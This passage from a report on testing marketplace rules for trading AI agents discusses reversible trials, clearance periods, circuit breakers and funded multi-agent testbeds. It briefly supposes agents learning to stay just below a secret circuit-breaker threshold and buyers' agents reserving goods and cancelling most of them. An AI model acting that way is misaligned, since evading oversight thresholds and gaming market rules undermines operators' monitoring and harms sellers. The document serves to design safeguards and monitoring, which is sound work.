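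### Making the rule easy to undo

A retest is of little use if the platform can't go back to the old rule. The platform could introduce the call market for one kind of phone for 90 days, then return to posted prices automatically unless it decides to renew. The old software has to keep working in the meantime, and sellers shouldn't have to sign long contracts or buy equipment that only the new rule requires.

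The platform can also add a clearance period, as Reid and colleagues suggest, during which people can cancel a trade before it becomes final. For example, if an agent buys a phone its principal already owns, a one-day clearance period gives the principal a day to notice and cancel. Reid and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which automatically slow or pause trading when activity passes a threshold. The platform should keep the threshold secret, or agents may learn to stay just below it.

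Reversibility has drawbacks. A clearance period delays every sale, and buyers' agents could abuse it by reserving ten phones and cancelling nine. An expiry date also gives sellers less reason to adapt, so a 90-day trial may look better than a permanent rule would. Some effects also remain after the old rule returns, since sellers who left may not come back and those who learned one another's prices will still know them.

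### What funders and public bodies want from testbeds

A single platform can copy its own software but not the private agents of hundreds of firms. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that organisations with agents in a common market test them together in a shared environment, and that the market's terms require this. If that isn't possible, a firm can test against a range of plausible trading partners it builds itself, but the results then depend on its guesses about them. On the open internet, where no operator sets the terms, nobody can make other firms take part.

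They also describe a wide gap between what current tests measure and what happens in deployment, and call for new standards for evaluating groups of agents. There is little real data to close this gap. The companies they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Walmart, for example, uses AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people.

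The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for testbeds that are scalable, realistic, safe and reproducible, and for ways to check simulations against data from real deployments. These aims can conflict. For example, the Foundation suggests simulating more agents by replacing the leading models with smaller ones trained to imitate them. That would save money, but the agents in the test would no longer be copies of those in the market, and the designer would have to show that the imitations respond to a rule change in the same way as the originals.

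In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists virtual marketplaces among the testbeds the foundation hopes to fund. Individual awards go up to $1 million. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that companies can take part but can't lead a project, so a trading platform with useful live data would need a university or a nonprofit as a partner.

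A policy memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution followed in September. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, the policy memo calls for sandboxes that test for conflict, collusion and manipulation between agents, and for continuous monitoring with automatic containment after launch.

The most concrete plan for a shared test site is in ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million for agents that negotiate and coordinate securely. ARIA and three partners, including Andon Labs, are building an "Arena" for testing such agents, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027.
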